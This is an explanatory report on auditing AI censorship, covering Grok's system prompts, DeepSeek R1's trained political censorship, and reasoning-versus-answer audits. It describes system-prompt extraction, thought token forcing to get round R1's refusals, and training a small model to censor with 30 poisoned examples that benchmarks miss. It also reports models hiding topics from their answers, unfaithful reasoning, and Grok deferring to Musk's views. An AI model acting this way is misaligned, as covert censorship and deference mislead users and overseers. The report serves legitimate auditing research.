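A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. A score of 0.89 means that the texts are broadly alike in meaning, not that 89% of the words match. In another of the study's checks, two visibly different wordings of a prompt from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code scored 0.94. The score is especially weak evidence about a single line. If a long prompt contained one sentence about Musk and the recovered text left it out, the score would probably change very little.

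A match with a published prompt may also not be independent evidence, because Grok could have learned the text in training or found it through a web search. When a user got Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, to display what looked like its prompt, Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching.

Tests with known prompts give a better idea of typical accuracy. Zheng and colleagues gave test prompts to four models, then compared the recovered text with the originals:

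| Model | Similarity with no protection | Similarity when told not to reveal the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 |

Grok scored 0.10 lower on the unprotected test prompt than on its published prompt. Prior exposure to the published text could explain the gap, but so could differences between the prompts.

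### Testing whether the text causes the restriction

Even an accurate copy of a prompt doesn't show which line changes the answers. If the company's API lets callers write the system message, an auditor can test this by putting the same sensitive questions to the same model in three conditions:

1. with no system message
2. with the full recovered text
3. with the recovered text minus the suspicious line

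If the restriction appears only with the full text, the line is enough to cause it in that model. If it appears in all three conditions, the cause is more likely to be the weights or a filter on the API. Matched questions about other public figures would show whether the line affects only the people it names. For an instruction to ignore certain sources, like the one about Musk and Trump, the test copy also needs a search tool so that it has sources to ignore.

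This test can't prove that the live service uses the line, because an invented instruction to ignore criticism of Musk might have the same effect as a real one. The auditor therefore also needs agreement across attempts, a published copy or, as in February 2025, confirmation from the company.

xAI used a similar method after the antisemitic posts in July, and reported that it had removed parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible. But a prompt works together with a model's training. The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt change alone could explain the posts, because in his view similar changes don't push other companies' models into racism. Running the same instructions on another company's model would help to show how much xAI's training contributed.

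### Recognising a prompt from its effects

An auditor may also be able to recognise a known prompt in a service whose instructions are hidden. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers alone can show that two services share a system prompt. They designed the method for companies that suspect someone has copied their prompt. It is meant to detect the effects of a system prompt, which *API-TAIL* is meant to tolerate when the prompt is unknown.

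For each of eight sets of questions, the researchers wrote an original prompt, a paraphrased copy and an unrelated prompt from the same broad field. They ran these on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, collecting 288,000 answers in all. For each question, they averaged the embeddings of three answers from each service and calculated

δ = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated)

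A positive δ means that the suspect service's answers are closer to the original's than the unrelated prompt's answers are.

The researchers report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comparison involving the copied prompt scores higher than one involving the unrelated prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. The average AUC was 0.876 when both services used the same model and 0.725 when they used different ones. A single question is therefore fairly weak evidence, especially when the models differ.

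Chen and colleagues suggest asking 25 questions and declaring a match if δ is positive for more than half. With a copied prompt, δ was positive for 78.6% of questions on average. At that rate, the rule would detect a copy more than 99.9% of the time if the questions were independent.

This rule's weakness is false alarms. Chen and colleagues assume that δ averages about zero when the suspect service uses an unrelated prompt. If δ is then positive as often as negative, the rule will wrongly flag about half of such services. Requiring 18 positive results out of 25 would reduce false alarms to about 2%, but would detect only about 85% of copies. Both figures still assume that the questions are independent.

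How well the method works also depends on the kind of answer. It did no better than chance in 11 of 128 combinations of models and question sets, although five of those used a dataset that had loaded incorrectly. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short answers, but made almost no difference on general-knowledge questions.

In a censorship audit, the method can show that two prompts have broadly similar effects, but not that their wording matches. Even completely rewritten copies had an AUC of at least 0.889. An instruction about Musk would have little effect on answers about medicine or mathematics, so two services could match closely on those subjects even if only one had the instruction. To detect it, the auditor would have to include questions whose answers it should affect.

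### What a clean prompt leaves open

A company can add instructions for only some questions. Walls tied the line about Musk and Trump to Grok's search results, so a prompt recovered from a chat without search might not have contained it. Instructions can also arrive later in a conversation. Willison, for example, describes a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex that adds prompts at the end of a turn. So an auditor needs to examine the instructions in the same kind of chat that produced the restriction.

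A system prompt with no political instructions doesn't show whether a filter or the model's weights censor its answers. The filter that stopped ChatGPT from writing "David Mayer" could have worked with any system prompt. Training can also produce a slant without an instruction. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's views before answering controversial questions. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but was made by xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said.

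xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's or the company's stated beliefs. If its explanation is right, a change to the prompt fixed a problem that no instruction had caused. Deleting a line and seeing a restriction disappear is good evidence that the line caused it, but adding a line that corrects a problem doesn't locate the cause.

The source of a change in a chatbot's behaviour can be hard to locate without a recovered instruction or a statement from the company. In April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 had both stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, even when the reporter rephrased the question. Because both models changed, the cause seems more likely to be something they shared, such as a prompt or search system, than separate retraining. This is only an inference from one reporter's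 tests.

### Which companies publish their prompts

As of late 2026, Anthropic is the clearest example of a large developer that still publishes its chat service's system prompts. In April, Willison (2026) called it the only major lab that did. He left out xAI, whose collection of prompts on GitHub may be out of date. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, listed the last change as six months old.

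The most detailed comparison is a table from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) again praised Anthropic for publishing its prompts.

| Developer | System prompts for its chat service | Date of latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, but not every version | November 2026 |
| xAI | Published on GitHub since May 2025, possibly out of date | May 2026 |
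| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Not published | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Not published | November 2025 |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign its safety chapter to report each model's system prompt and the topics the model is meant to refuse. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see the prompts.

The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepSeek does not disclose the system prompt of its hosted service. However, researchers can test DeepSeek's open-weight models, such as R1, without that prompt.

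## Censorship trained into DeepSeek R1's weights

If DeepSeek trained R1 to censor, the censorship should appear even when someone runs the published weights without the company's filters or system prompt. Naseh and colleagues looked for it in a May 2025 study that measured which subjects R1 censors, compared R1 with related models, and trained a small model to behave the same way.

### Collecting the questions

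The researchers began with 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet and the website China Digital Times had archived. From these they drew up 96 categories of sensitive people, events and subjects, and GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on them. The other questions came from two very large collections of Twitter and Reddit posts, which the researchers filtered for clear English questions about China. From all the questions, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored and that none of the three comparison models had flagged as unsafe.

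R1 normally writes out its reasoning between two markers before it answers. When it censored a question, it wrote both markers with nothing between them. In 97.3% of these cases, it then gave a template answer that praised China or restated the government's position. In the other 2.7%, it refused, often with a stock sentence that began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, one sensitive part in a longer prompt can make R1 skip its reasoning.

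Empty reasoning is a useful sign of censorship because a program can detect it without judging the answer, but it also occurs in answers that aren't refusals. Rager and colleagues checked it on a 70-billion-parameter distilled model, using equal numbers of refusals and other answers. The reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the answers with empty reasoning were refusals, which implies that about 64% of the other answers had empty reasoning too. Some of the other answers with empty reasoning were short, harmless replies, and some were long statements of the Communist Party's position, which Naseh and colleagues would have counted as censorship.

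Skipping the reasoning doesn't do much to cause a refusal either. When Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip it on 100 harmless requests, the model refused three, including one about types of tea. They also compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of the answer:

S = [score(Sorry) − score(Okay)] without reasoning / [score(Sorry) − score(Okay)] with reasoning

S came to 3.43, which the researchers took as evidence that skipping makes refusal more likely. That holds only if both differences are positive. If "Sorry" scored below "Okay" in both conditions, a ratio above 1 would mean refusal had become less likely. The three refusals in 100 are easier to interpret than S.

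### How much R1 censors

The researchers kept only the English questions that R1 censored, so its censorship rate on the final 10,030 is 100%. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions and the researchers kept about 1,033 of them, so R1 censored at least 89% of GPT-4o's questions.

For a better estimate, GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86 of the 96. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958 to 1962. A score of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, because at that rate R1 would censor all 30 questions about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The categories came from an archive of censored material, so these rates describe the subjects most likely to trigger censorship, not questions about China in general.

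The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the 10,030 questions into three languages:

| Language | Share censored |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 99.6% |
| Korean | 81.3% |
| Farsi | 61.2% |

Some decline from 100% was to be expected because R1's answers vary, and even the English questions would probably not all be censored a second time. The Chinese result suggests that this effect is small. R1's censorship therefore seems weaker in Korean and Farsi, possibly because DeepSeek's training data contained fewer censored examples in those languages. Part of the gap could also come from the measurement, because GPT-4.1 classified answers as censored or not using instructions that described both the question and the answer as English.

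### Where the models ran

These results are evidence about R1's weights only if no company filter stood in the way. The hosting differed from model to model:

| Model | Where Naseh and colleagues ran it | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Not stated | 100%, by construction |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft's Azure cloud | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models | Their own graphics processors | 0.15% to 0.30% |
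| R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained R1 | Perplexity's API | 0% |

Naseh and colleagues write that R1's censorship persists in private copies, but they don't name the machine or service they used to query it. The largest setup they describe has four A100 processors, with at most 320 GB of memory in total. Even a 4-bit copy of R1 needs about 336 GB, so they probably used a cloud host or DeepSeek's own API.

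The answers themselves make a filter unlikely. When DeepSeek's filter blocks a question, it returns an error or cuts the answer off, as browser recordings by Ablove and colleagues showed, rather than writing a paragraph about Taiwan. R1 also summarised and translated the 1,965 deleted articles, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, with no sign of censorship. A filter that looked for forbidden words would have stopped many of those requests. R1 seems to have learned to censor its answers to direct questions, but not its summaries or translations of the same material.

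DeepSeek used V3, its general-purpose model, in training R1. V3 gave template answers to 1,296 of the questions and refused 48, mostly about Tiananmen. Azure may run its own filters, which could explain some of the refusals but are unlikely to explain answers praising China. The questions were chosen because R1 censored them, so V3 was bound to censor fewer. But that selection can't explain a gap this large, because R1 also censored over 90% of new questions in most categories. DeepSeek's later training probably made R1 much more restrictive than V3, deliberately or not.

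### Teaching a small model to censor

To find out how many examples it takes to pass this behaviour on, Naseh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. They mixed as many as 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan into these examples. After five passes through the data, they asked the model 200 other questions about Taiwan.

With 30 censored examples, under 3% of the training data, the model censored 191 of the 200. With ten, it censored 82%. Choosing a more varied set of ten questions made little difference (84.5%), but replacing R1's ten answers with a single fixed refusal raised the rate to 98.5%, probably because a sentence that never changes is easier to learn.

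Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the change. Adding the 30 examples lowered the model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 84.6% to 81.2%, and its scores on two other tests rose slightly. But the model also censored more questions on Chinese subjects other than Taiwan, and it began to answer ordinary biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning first.

A developer could therefore add censorship to a model with a few dozen examples, or add it accidentally by training on data copied from another model. Someone checking the training data could easily overlook so few examples.

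The experiment is much weaker evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1. R1 is nearly a hundred times larger than the Qwen model and went through several stages of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. DeepSeek may have used thousands of political examples, or rewarded approved answers without writing any examples. The proportion of such examples may also matter more than their number, and 30 would be 0.004% of the about 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. The Qwen model may also have been easy to train this way, since Frank found that Qwen2.5-7B already gave heavily slanted answers to political questions in Chinese. Repeating the experiment on a model from outside China would show how much that existing slant helped.

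### Why two studies disagree about the distilled models

If ten examples can have this much effect, it is odd that DeepSeek's own distilled models censored almost nothing. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025), published a month earlier, found the opposite. Three of the same six models skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts.

| Distilled model | Empty reasoning, then a template or refusal (Naseh and colleagues) | Skipped reasoning (Cyberey and Evans) | Skipped reasoning and refused (Cyberey and Evans) |
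|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.01% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.03% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.07% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

The three models skipped their reasoning on 2% to 3% of harmless prompts and 2% to 5% of harmful ones, so the effect was largely confined to politics. Prompts about Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests mostly led to refusals, while those about the status of Taiwan and Tibet mostly led to official statements. Political censorship sometimes appeared in answers to unrelated questions. When asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, the 7B model skipped its reasoning and responded that "in China, we adhere to the core socialist values".

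The two studies counted different things, but this explains little of the gap. Skipped reasoning is a broad measure, but even the figures for responses that both skipped reasoning and refused are about 80 to 140 times the highest total Naseh and colleagues found for any distilled model (0.30%).

Cyberey and Evans also used different prompts, drawn from two public sets. Naseh and colleagues had rejected one of these sets because so many of its prompts were harmful in themselves, but harmfulness can't explain the skipped reasoning, because plainly harmful prompts rarely caused it. The other set, DECCP, consists of questions that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct had refused to answer. (Qwen2 came out seven months before R1, so Naseh and colleagues were wrong to believe that R1 was the first open-weight model with political censorship in its weights.) The distilled models in this test descend from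 the next Qwen generation, Qwen2.5, and may have inherited some of its refusals. But they can't have inherited the empty reasoning, because the ordinary Qwen2.5 models have no separate reasoning section.

Naseh and colleagues' questions should have been at least as provocative, because R1 had censored every one. Most were social media posts, which may be wordier and less direct, but about 1,033 were plain questions written by GPT-4o. If a distilled model had skipped its reasoning on 60% of those alone, it would have done so about 620 times. The highest total for any distilled model, by any of the study's measures, was about 30.

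Sampling settings can be ruled out almost entirely, because both studies used a temperature of 0.6. Even a different temperature would change only how strongly a model favours its most likely next word, not which word is most likely, so it couldn't turn something a model does three times in four into something it almost never does.

The remaining possibility is the chat template. Cyberey and Evans used one that ended with the marker that opens the reasoning. If the model then produced a single line break, it went on to reason, but if it produced a double one, it closed the reasoning section at once. DeepSeek knew about this. In *Update README.md*, msr2000 added a note to the R1 models' instructions, warning that the models tend to skip their reasoning on certain queries. msr2000 didn't mention politics, but advised users to start every response with the opening marker and a single line break,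 so that the model doesn't generate the line break itself.

DeepSeek also changed the official template of its distilled models to insert the marker automatically. The company Neural Magic had copied DeepSeek's files on the day of release, before this change. In *Update tokenizer_config.json*, a request on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, erichartford told Neural Magic that its copy of the 70B model often skipped its reasoning because it lacked the new template. Neural Magic's other quantized R1 models needed the same update.

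If Naseh and colleagues' template included the line break, their distilled models had to begin reasoning every time. They also found that R1 itself usually answers these questions in full when made to reason first. In nearly all of their few remaining refusals, the model wrote some reasoning first, though it wasn't always coherent. In one, about Tiananmen Square, the reasoning was a greeting in which the model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1. This is roughly what one would expect from a model forced to write reasoning where it would otherwise have written none.

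The template could also have caused a counting error. On 9 February 2025, robinxw pointed out in *Update tokenizer_config.json*, a proposed change to the 7B model's template, that the opening marker doesn't appear in the model's response when the template supplies it. A program that searched responses for an opening marker followed immediately by a closing one would miss every response in which the model skipped its reasoning. Naseh and colleagues don't give their template, so neither explanation is certain. Running one distilled model on both sets of prompts, with and without the line break, would settle the question, and the 7B model needs only one graphics processor.

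Rager and colleagues found further evidence that the distilled models censor. They studied the 70B version, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on R1's outputs. It refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests and other subjects sensitive in China, while the original Llama model answered requests on the same subjects. Naseh and colleagues, however, had found censorship in only 0.15% of the same distilled model's answers.

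The Llama comparison is also some of the best evidence that the restriction is in R1. Meta's model didn't have the restriction and the distilled model did, so it must have come from DeepSeek's training data, which R1 had produced. The stock refusal in the distilled copies matches R1's word for word. Rager and colleagues could also read the distilled model's internal scores for individual words, which is possible only when running the weights directly, without DeepSeek's service.

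The template may also help explain why Arbabi and Kerschbaum found that R1 on Amazon's Bedrock gave unremarkable answers to 100 questions about China, even though the model censors over 90% of questions in most sensitive categories. If Bedrock followed DeepSeek's advice and forced the model to reason, much of the trained censorship would have disappeared. The questions and possibly the version of R1 also differed, so this is only one possible explanation. Still, an auditor who gets an open answer from an outside host can't conclude that the weights are uncensored without knowing how the host formats its prompts.

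### Retraining as a test

Researchers can also locate a restriction by retraining the model, which changes its weights, and checking whether the restriction goes away. Retraining doesn't affect a filter outside the model. If the same machine, running the same software, censors a question before retraining and answers it afterwards, a filter can't have been the cause. A hidden system prompt is harder to exclude because retraining might teach the model to ignore it, so the auditor has to control the system prompt too.

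The AI search company Perplexity carried out the best-known retraining of R1, to make a usable product rather than to run an experiment. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes how the company identified about 300 censored subjects and built a multilingual detector for them. Perplexity used the detector to collect 40,000 user prompts and trained R1 on factual answers to such questions. According to *R1 1776*, the retrained model's page on Hugging Face, the company tested it on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages, using human annotators and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers. Its mathematics and reasoning scores matched the original's.

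Naseh and colleagues sent R1-1776 all 10,030 of their questions and found neither template answers nor refusals. R1 and R1-1776 may have run on different hosts, so this wasn't a clean before-and-after test. Together with the results from the distilled models, it is still strong evidence that R1's weights contain the censorship. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to remove censorship and the Taiwan experiment used 30 to add it, but Perplexity didn't report how few would have been enough, so the difference doesn't show that removal takes far more data.

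R1-1776's answers don't reliably show what R1 already knew, because Perplexity's training data may have supplied some of the facts and introduced some errors. Two AI judges compared the accuracy of R1-1776's answers to 600 of the questions with the accuracy of R1's answers when it was made to reason. GPT-4.1 chose R1 as more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 chose it 62.5% of the time. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

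### Searching for topics nobody thought to test

Researchers who test a model with a fixed list of questions can only find censorship they expected. Rager and colleagues built a program that searches for forbidden topics by itself. It starts with a vague phrase, "a sensitive topic", and gets the model to list related topics it shouldn't discuss. The program then removes duplicates. Because the model might list topics it is willing to discuss, the program has the model write six requests about each new one. If the model refuses at least half of them, the program marks the topic as forbidden and uses it as a starting point for the next round.

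The researchers tested the method on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose developers have published the data they used to teach it to refuse. That data covers 36 topics, and the method found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, according to the paper's summary, though the breakdown by category adds up to 30. This was only slightly better than asking Tulu to name its forbidden topics, which found 28 with fewer prompts.

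The advantage was much larger with the 70B distilled R1. Asking the model directly revealed almost none of the subjects sensitive in China, while the search program found many. However, the method can't determine why a model refuses a topic. Developers may have trained it to refuse that topic specifically, or it may have generalised from training on something else.

### Censorship that came back

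Rager and colleagues used the same program to find that quantizing the 70B version of R1-1776 to 8 bits brought refusals back. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model reasoned about the question and described the protests, while the 8-bit model left its reasoning empty and gave the original R1's stock refusal.

The original behaviour must have survived the retraining in some form, because random damage from rounding might cause more mistakes or refusals but would be unlikely to produce that exact sentence in the same format. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes R1's censorship as neither a detachable mask nor an immutable essence. This result fits that description because Perplexity could suppress the behaviour but hadn't erased it.

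*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a forum post, speculates that Perplexity may have taught the model to answer in a way so fragile that small numerical errors broke it. A commenter suggested that the retraining changed the weights by less than the rounding in quantization does, so the rounding reversed the retraining.

The arithmetic makes the commenter's version less straightforward than it sounds. In a simple form of quantization, each weight w becomes

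s × round(w/s)

where s is the step between the values that can be stored. Suppose retraining raised a weight by a tenth of a step. About nine times out of ten, the old and new values would round to the same number, and the change would vanish. But one time in ten the new value would cross a boundary and move a whole step. Over many weights, the average change would still be a tenth of a step, with a good deal of noise added.

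Rounding would erase the change completely only if the original weights were already at or near values that could be stored. A small change would then round back to the same stored value, because it would be less than half the gap to the next one. Another commenter noted that DeepSeek trained R1 in an 8-bit format, so this could apply to the full-size model, provided that format and the 8-bit format used for rounding allow similar values. It is less likely for the 70B model that Rager and colleagues tested, because its weights started out as Meta's.

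Nobody in the forum discussion has tested this, but researchers could. They can download the 70B model from before and after Perplexity's retraining, subtract one set of weights from the other, and compare the differences with the size of the rounding step. They could also round the weights by several methods. If the refusals returned with only some of those methods, fragility would be the better explanation.

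## DeepSeek's visible reasoning compared with its answers

When R1 reasons before answering a sensitive question, an auditor can compare the reasoning with the answer. If something appears only in the reasoning, the model generated it and then left it out of the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for 646 topics, using R1 through DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025.

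### The topics and the baseline

The topics came from China Digital Times, the archive that Naseh and colleagues also used. Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. The researchers classed 286 topics as episodic (tied to a specific event) and 360 as thematic (about a broader issue). They put each one into the same request, written in Chinese: "Please comment on this social issue in China: [topic]". Two topics, "VPN" and "Xi's Moments", were in English.

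The baseline requests covered 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming, the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and internet censorship in Iran, and omitted the words "in China". Because the baseline has no harmless Chinese topics as matched controls, a difference from it could reflect how R1 writes about China in general.

Qiu and colleagues defined two types of censorship. In Type 1, a "hard refusal", the API returns neither reasoning nor an answer. In Type 2, "semantic divergence", the reasoning is about the topic, but the answer is off-topic and contains none of the topic's key terms.

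| Result | Topics | Share of all 646 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: the error "Content Exists Risk" | 4 | 0.6% |
| Type 1: a blank reply | 8 | 1.2% |
| Type 2: keywords in the reasoning but none in the answer | 72 | 11.1% |
| At least one keyword in the answer | 562 | 87.0% |

The 11.1% is the share of all 646 topics, although the paper describes it as a share of the non-empty replies. None of the 20 baseline topics produced either type, but with so few topics, that would happen about one time in ten even if R1 omitted the keywords just as often on foreign subjects.

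### Two layers in one audit

The "Content Exists Risk" error comes with status code 400, which normally means that the request was faulty. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, got the same error from DeepSeek for correctly formatted requests. A model only produces text and can't set the status code, so software outside the model must have sent the error.

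*错误说明* ("Error descriptions"), in Moonshot's documentation for its Kimi API, says that either the user's input or the generated text can cause a comparable error. DeepSeek's four errors arrived without any reasoning, which is consistent with an input filter. But as with the browser recordings, the server could have generated text and withheld it.

The eight blank replies are weaker evidence because either a filter or a server fault could have caused them, and the researchers don't report resending those requests. If faults blanked 1.2% of replies at random, a baseline of 20 replies would contain no blanks about 78% of the time.

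The 72 omissions probably have a different source. R1 writes its reasoning and its answer as one continuous text, so the two can differ without separate software changing the answer. The likely causes are the weights or a hidden system prompt. If a filter had inserted stored text, the same sentences should appear in answers on many topics. Qiu and colleagues attribute the omissions to "internal filtering mechanisms or alignment constraints", which doesn't specify where they originate. Testing a local copy of R1 on the 72 topics, with the prompts formatted in the same way, would narrow down the source.

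Adding the two types together gives 84 censored topics, or 13%. If the omissions come from the weights, running the model locally without DeepSeek's filter would fix at most 12 of them, so the total would overstate the filter's effect. A combined figure can also hide changes over time. A company could relax its filter while training the model to omit more, and the total might stay the same.

Dai and colleagues' own figures have this problem. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, they asked DeepSeek's V3 and two OpenAI models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages, in English and in Chinese translation for DeepSeek. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Because the researchers' program counted API errors and written refusals alike, the total doesn't show how many of DeepSeek's refusals came from the filter.

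DeepSeek's refusals were very consistent. Its result changed between rounds for only seven pages in English and three in Chinese, while GPT-4.1's changed for 173. In the browser recordings by Ablove and colleagues, consistency was a sign of input filters. It is weaker evidence here, because a model that repeats a page word for word gives an output filter the same text to check every time.

Pooling results can also make censorship look like caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help spread political claims, and Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. After testing models on 50 factual claims critical of China, its researchers concluded that political censorship, not safety training, explained part of the results for two Chinese companies' models. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, helped with 83% of those claims and 70% of the ordinary political claims.

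### How an answer scores zero

To find omissions, Qiu and colleagues split each topic into words with a program called Jieba and counted how many of those words appeared in each text:

relevance score = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

The topic "VPN" shows how this works. VPNs are programs that people in China use to get around the national firewall. The full request was "Please comment on this social issue in China: VPN". Because the topic is a single word, its score can only be 100 or 0. Suppose R1's reasoning contains "VPN". An answer that discusses "tools for crossing the firewall" without using the word scores 0, and the topic counts as Type 2 censorship even though the answer is on the subject. An answer that declares that China manages VPNs according to law and that its internet is open scores 100, and the topic counts as uncensored.

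The definition of Type 2 requires an off-topic answer, but the count of 72 depends only on keywords. It may include on-topic answers that used other words, and it misses answers that name the subject but steer the narrative.

Even so, sensitive topics scored statistically significantly lower than the baseline, whether thematic (p = 0.029) or episodic (p = 0.001). Censorship was most common for the legal system, politics and history, and absent for the 22 topics on science and technology and the 15 on the environment and rural life. Most of the Type 2 cases involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. This variation among Chinese topics is better evidence of a political restriction than the comparison with 20 foreign topics.

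Naseh and colleagues found far more censorship in R1 than Qiu and colleagues did. They studied R1 itself, and the distilled models they tested censored almost nothing, so Qiu and colleagues are mistaken in suggesting that the earlier study used distilled models with stricter moderation. Part of the gap must come from how the studies measured censorship, since a template answer that repeats the government's position on Taiwan would pass a keyword test.

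The two studies also found different things in R1's reasoning. The reasoning was empty when R1 censored its answers to Naseh and colleagues' questions, but in this study it contained at least one keyword for every topic outside Type 1. DeepSeek's API may have made R1 reason before answering, which weakens its trained censorship. Asking R1 to "comment" on a topic instead of asking a direct question could also have made a difference.

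### An "expected" answer from another model

A keyword count can't show what a full answer would have contained, so Qiu and colleagues tried to construct one. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1 writes both its reasoning and its answer, but they believed that it passes its reasoning to a base model that writes the answer. V3 is a different model with its own restrictions, and it received only the reasoning, not the original request.

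Judging by the words that V3 used and R1 left out, the problem may be that V3 was reviewing someone else's notes. On the thematic topics, the most common of these words were the Chinese for "review", "dimension" and "objective", which were missing from 114, 91 and 87 of R1's answers. On the episodic topics, "suggestion" and "improve" were also common. The researchers took this as a sign that R1 avoids evaluation and analysis, but a model reviewing notes would also be expected to use these words. "Transparency", missing from 52 of the episodic answers, looks more political, though a reviewer might use it too.

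The researchers also compared how often each word appeared. On thematic topics, R1 used "government" less often than V3 in 77 cases and more often in 29. That gives a ratio of 0.38 (29/77), and they treated any ratio up to 0.5 as a sign of suppression. If they compared raw counts, longer V3 replies alone could produce low ratios for many words.

Their evidence of propaganda is even weaker. R1 used "innovation", "enhance", "influence" and "face" more often than V3 on thematic topics, and these words are among the 500 most frequent in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. But they are also ordinary words, and on episodic topics R1 used "influence" less often than V3.

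Finally, they scored the overall similarity of the two answers with TF-IDF, a method that gives each word a weight based on its frequency in a text and its rarity across texts. The paper gives the rarity part as

log(N / (1 + d))

where N is the number of texts and d is how many of them contain the word. Here N is 2. A word found in both answers gets log(2/3), or about −0.41, and a word found in only one gets log(2/2), which is zero. Taken literally, the formula ignores every word that one of the answers omits, which is exactly what the audit was meant to find. The researchers also write that all the values are non-negative, so their software probably used a different version of the formula.

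The similarity between R1's reasoning and its answers was a poor guide to censorship in every version. Every answer on historical issues scored at least 0.40, although about a quarter of those topics counted as censored. The researchers suggest that R1 may have strayed from the subject in both its reasoning and its answer, which comparing the two can't reveal.

### The list of subjects to avoid

Days after R1's release, Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, wrote the first words of R1's reasoning themselves and let the model continue. They call this *thought token forcing*.

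In one test, researchers asked R1 in English what happened at the Tiananmen Square protests. They supplied the opening, written as if R1 were recalling that its training forbade sensitive topics and starting a numbered list of points never to mention. R1 filled in seven: the 1989 protests, Falun Gong, Uighur separatists, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. When they repeated the test in Chinese, R1 instead listed five general categories of misconduct involving the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

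This is poor evidence of a real instruction. The opening words already contained the claim that a list existed, and the question included the first item. If a system prompt had contained a fixed list, the items should also have been similar in both languages. Training doesn't normally leave a model with a written rule that it can look up, either.

R1 could list the usual censored subjects accurately even if DeepSeek had not trained it to avoid them, because it has learned from a great deal of text about Chinese censorship. Researchers could test this by giving the same opening to a model that answers questions on those subjects freely. If that model wrote the same list, the list would reflect general knowledge. Rager and Bau don't report such a test, and they caution that they do not fully understand the causal link between the lists and R1's behaviour.

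The subjects match ones that R1 censors, so the list is a useful source of test questions. A learned habit best explains the censorship, but the evidence for that comes from R1's refusals, not from the list. Rager's later search program added the missing check for refusals.

In another, more informative test, the researchers gave R1 an opening that only claimed to know the answer, and R1 described the students' and workers' demands, martial law and the use of military force. Such specific details are good evidence that R1's weights contain information about the protests.

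It is less clear what had blocked the information. The refusal that Rager and Bau quote for comparison offers to chat about "math, coding, and logic problems instead". This differs from the stock refusal that Naseh and colleagues found in R1, and it may have come from the filter on DeepSeek's chat service. If so, something besides the opening words changed between the two answers.

### Whether reasoning explains the answer

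Reasoning text is also model output and may not reflect what caused the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 research led by Yanda Chen, which found that the rate at which reasoning models disclosed using a hint was often below 20%.

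*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test with more favourable results, in which R1 and two other reasoning models were substantially more open about such influences than ordinary models, although the test used only one kind of hint. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it, but models also keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Commenting on a political topic doesn't require a long calculation, so R1's reasoning on these topics may have had little influence on its answers.

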